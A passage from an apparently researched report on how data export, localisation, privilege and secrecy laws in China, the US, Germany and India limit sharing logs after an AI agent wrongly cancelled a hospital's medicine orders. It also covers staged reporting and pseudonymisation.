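Article 36 does not stop a company from sending a log to a business partner abroad, but other export limits apply. Under rules from March 2024, a company can usually send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a security assessment or a special contract. The exemption does not cover operators of critical infrastructure, sensitive data such as health records, or "important data", which Chinese authorities list in catalogues. Chen (2025) explains in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the same limits apply when a company collects evidence for an internal investigation.

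China has stricter rules for unpatched security flaws. The maker of a network product must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). The same rules forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. A Chinese security team that found the skipped approval check could therefore tell the Singapore operator, which makes the product, but could not warn the German supplier before the details were published.

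### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States restricts exports of personal data to certain countries for national security reasons. The rule has applied since April 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Data Security*. It limits access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by companies and people with close ties to them.

The US Justice Department's final rule applies mainly to large amounts of data about Americans, but it also covers certain data about government sites and staff in any amount. *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* sets out the thresholds for large amounts, which are more than 10,000 people for health or financial data and more than 100,000 for certain identifiers, such as social security numbers, counted over twelve months. An agent that handled orders for 40 new American patients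 a day would pass the health threshold in about eight months, even though no single log entry looks like bulk data.

The rule would hardly affect the medicine case, which involves German patients and no country on the list. It could matter if a Chinese company owned half of the Singapore operator and the operator's customers included American hospitals. A US hospital group could then hire the operator to process such data only under federal security requirements, and could not sell the data to the operator. The rule does not cover trade secrets or transfers that federal law or certain international agreements require.

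### Data that must stay in approved countries

Localisation laws limit where companies may keep or process certain data, which goes further than setting conditions on transfers. Germany has had such a rule for health care since July 2024, in section 393 of Book V of its Social Code. It applies to doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and other providers (Fieldfisher's *Health data in the cloud* lists several), and to companies that process data for them. The rule concerns the public health insurance system, which covers about 90% of the population, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*.

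According to BVMed, these organisations may use a cloud service for patients' data only if the data is stored and opened in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or a country with an adequacy decision. Standard contractual clauses are not enough to allow access from elsewhere, so an engineer in Singapore may not open the data remotely, even if the server is in Frankfurt. The service also needs a particular security audit, and the organisation that processes the data needs an establishment in Germany.

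Under BVMed's rule of thumb, a service is a cloud service if a third party gives users remote access to applications and data through accounts. The Singapore ordering server seems to fit this definition, so the hospital should keep Ms K.'s name out of any order that reaches the server. The order could still include a doctor's name, because the rule covers patients' health data.

The private hospitals' association, BDPK (2026), wants parliament to amend section 393 to accept every transfer that the GDPR allows. It objects that some people interpret the rule so strictly that even a theoretical possibility of access from a country without an adequacy decision breaks it. BDPK proposes making the change through a health data bill, which was before parliament in October (Deutscher Bundestag, *Umfassende Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen geplant*, 2026). Sachs, quoted in heise online's *Consultants*,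 argues that the rule breaches the GDPR and is therefore inapplicable, but expects that a company acting on this view would end up before the Court of Justice. Until a court or parliament decides otherwise, a hospital would take a considerable risk by ignoring the rule.

Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store transaction data in India. If a company processes a domestic payment abroad, it must delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever comes first. The company also needs the central bank's approval to share the data with a foreign regulator. If an AI agent paid the wrong Indian supplier and somebody noticed two days later, investigators would have to look for the payment record in India.

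### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose for processing the data requires. But an investigator may want the complete text the model read a year earlier, and nobody can know in advance which log entries will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues regard balancing forensic value against data minimisation as an open research problem.

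The conflict is smaller once an incident is known. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data a company needs to meet a legal duty or defend a claim. Ms K. could also require the supplier to preserve her data if she needed it for her own claim. Before an incident, the supplier could, for example, delete prompts after three months but keep times, order numbers and results for a year. It could stop all deletion for a task as soon as anyone reported a problem.

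Sending a log abroad makes deletion harder because each recipient adds another copy to track. If the supplier later erases an employee's details, it normally has to inform everyone who received them, including the Singapore operator.

### Lawyers, police and state secrets

A company's lawyers may advise it to say little until they know who is liable. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the supplier could not make its log privileged by sending it to a US lawyer. A lawyer's analysis of why the agent cancelled the orders might be protected.

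Technical reports are harder to protect with legal privilege. After a data theft at the US bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security company. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the security company would have written a similar one for business reasons. Under US law, a company that gives a privileged report to an authority usually loses the privilege. The rules also differ between countries. In EU competition cases, for instance, advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged.

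These risks justify separating facts from legal opinions, but not withholding a warning. The supplier could tell the hospital on the first day which orders the agent had cancelled, and address fault in a later document.

If a thief used the supplier's token, police may ask for the incident to be kept secret, since a public notice could prompt the thief to destroy evidence. California's data breach law lets a company delay notifying affected people while police believe that notice would harm an investigation. This kind of delay is appropriate for details such as the thief's network addresses. The hospital still has to be told immediately that its medicine is not coming, and telling it reveals little about the investigation.

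State secrecy is harder to limit in this way because a government may refuse to explain what it is withholding. China's Data Security Law sets stricter controls on "core" data, which includes data on national security and important aspects of people's livelihoods. A Chinese authority could conceivably apply that label to records of a serious medicine shortage. Other governments also classify information, so an incident involving an AI agent used by a military or intelligence service might never appear in a shared report.

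### Sharing evidence without sending the whole log

#### Codes in place of names

The supplier could replace "Employee 0417" with a random code and keep the key in Germany. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU banking agency had given shareholders' comments to a consultancy, with codes instead of names. The court held that such data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. By that reasoning, the coded log might not be personal data for the Singapore operator, although the case did not concern transfers abroad. The supplier would still have to treat the log as personal data because it has the key.

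Codes help much less under the other laws. Under the US rule, data counts towards the thresholds even if it is anonymised or encrypted (US Department of Justice, *Data Security Program*, 2025). China's Article 36 covers any record, with or without names. Codes also fail when the remaining details identify someone. For example, a rare medicine, a ward and a treatment date could be enough to identify Ms K.

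#### Logs that stay in their own country

Each company could keep its log in its own country and share only hashes and answers to specific questions. For example, the supplier could ask whether the server received a request to cancel order 88213 at 21:04. If both sides had stored a hash of the exact request, they could compare the hashes without exchanging the text. A match would show that the server received what the agent sent, but not why the model chose that order. If the server had added even one space before hashing, the hashes would differ even though the request was the same in substance.

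If an engineer at the Singapore company views personal data remotely, the GDPR generally treats this as a transfer, even if the file never leaves Germany. An independent expert in Germany could instead read the whole log and send the other companies a summary without personal data. Those companies would have to trust the expert, since a summary can omit a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

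Authorities could also publish combined figures from many reports, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could file false reports to isolate a real one. If an authority publishes figures only for groups of at least five incidents, a competitor could submit four invented reports, subtract them from the published total and learn the details of the fifth.

#### Reports in stages

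The first notice rarely needs any personal data. The supplier could immediately send Singapore the time, the tool's name, the order numbers and a request to preserve records. It could send further entries once it had a legal ground and had removed what the operator did not need. Lawyers could then review the full log without delaying the warning, but the supplier still could not legally send data that the law requires to stay in the country.

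#### Contracts and agreements between authorities

Standard clauses work best if the companies sign them before anything goes wrong. The clauses require the foreign recipient to tell the sender, where the law allows, if an authority demands the data, and to challenge the demand if there are good reasons to think it is unlawful. They do not bind the foreign government. They also protect only personal data, so the supplier would need separate promises covering prices, credentials and weaknesses, as well as a right to see the server's log.

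Agreements between authorities would help most with official reports, because Germany and Singapore could settle in advance what each may send and how people can enforce their rights. These agreements take time to negotiate, and they do not let an authority compel a company to produce its log unless national law provides that power. Authorities can use mutual legal assistance treaties to compel evidence, but the process often takes months and is designed for criminal cases, and an agent's mistake may not involve a crime.

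### Whether the three companies could rebuild the event

The three companies could probably reconstruct the cancellations lawfully if the German supplier coordinated the work and they exchanged only the necessary entries.

| Record | Who would send it to whom | Main limit | Could they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and proposed calls | US company to supplier | The contract between them, and whether the US company kept the records | Probably |
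| Order numbers, times and trace ID | Supplier to Singapore operator | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Server's entries for the cancelled orders | Singapore operator to supplier | Singapore's requirement of comparable protection for personal data | Yes, without other customers' entries |
| Order list that the model misread | Supplier to US company | Data minimisation and health data | Yes, after removing notes about patients |
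| Server's program and manufacturers' replies | Singapore operator to supplier | Trade secrets | Only if the operator agrees |

The GDPR does not restrict transfers into the EU, so bringing the records together in Germany avoids several problems. The supplier could match the entries by trace ID, and the US company could test whether its model makes the same mistake with a cleaned list. If removing the patient notes made the mistake disappear, the notes might have confused the model. The supplier could then replace them with invented notes of the same length and form.

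This assessment is based on general law, because no published ruling appears to deal with agent logs. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026, and in any case data protection authorities and courts interpret the GDPR, rather than the AI Office. A cautious lawyer might therefore reach a stricter conclusion about some of these entries.

The plan would also fail in part if the Singapore operator stored its log in Shanghai. The operator could probably send the supplier a few entries without personal data, but it could not give them to the German authorities without Chinese approval. It is unclear whether the supplier could then pass its copy to those authorities, because Article 36 does not mention data that has already left China lawfully. The operator might avoid the risk by refusing to send anything.

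The supplier has its own reason to hesitate. The agent sent the order list with Ms K.'s details to the US company at about 21:04, when it queried the model about what to cancel. If the supplier had no legal ground for that transfer, reconstructing the event would expose a privacy violation that nobody had noticed. If the violation amounted to a personal data breach, the supplier might have to report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours, even though no law required a report about the cancelled medicine.
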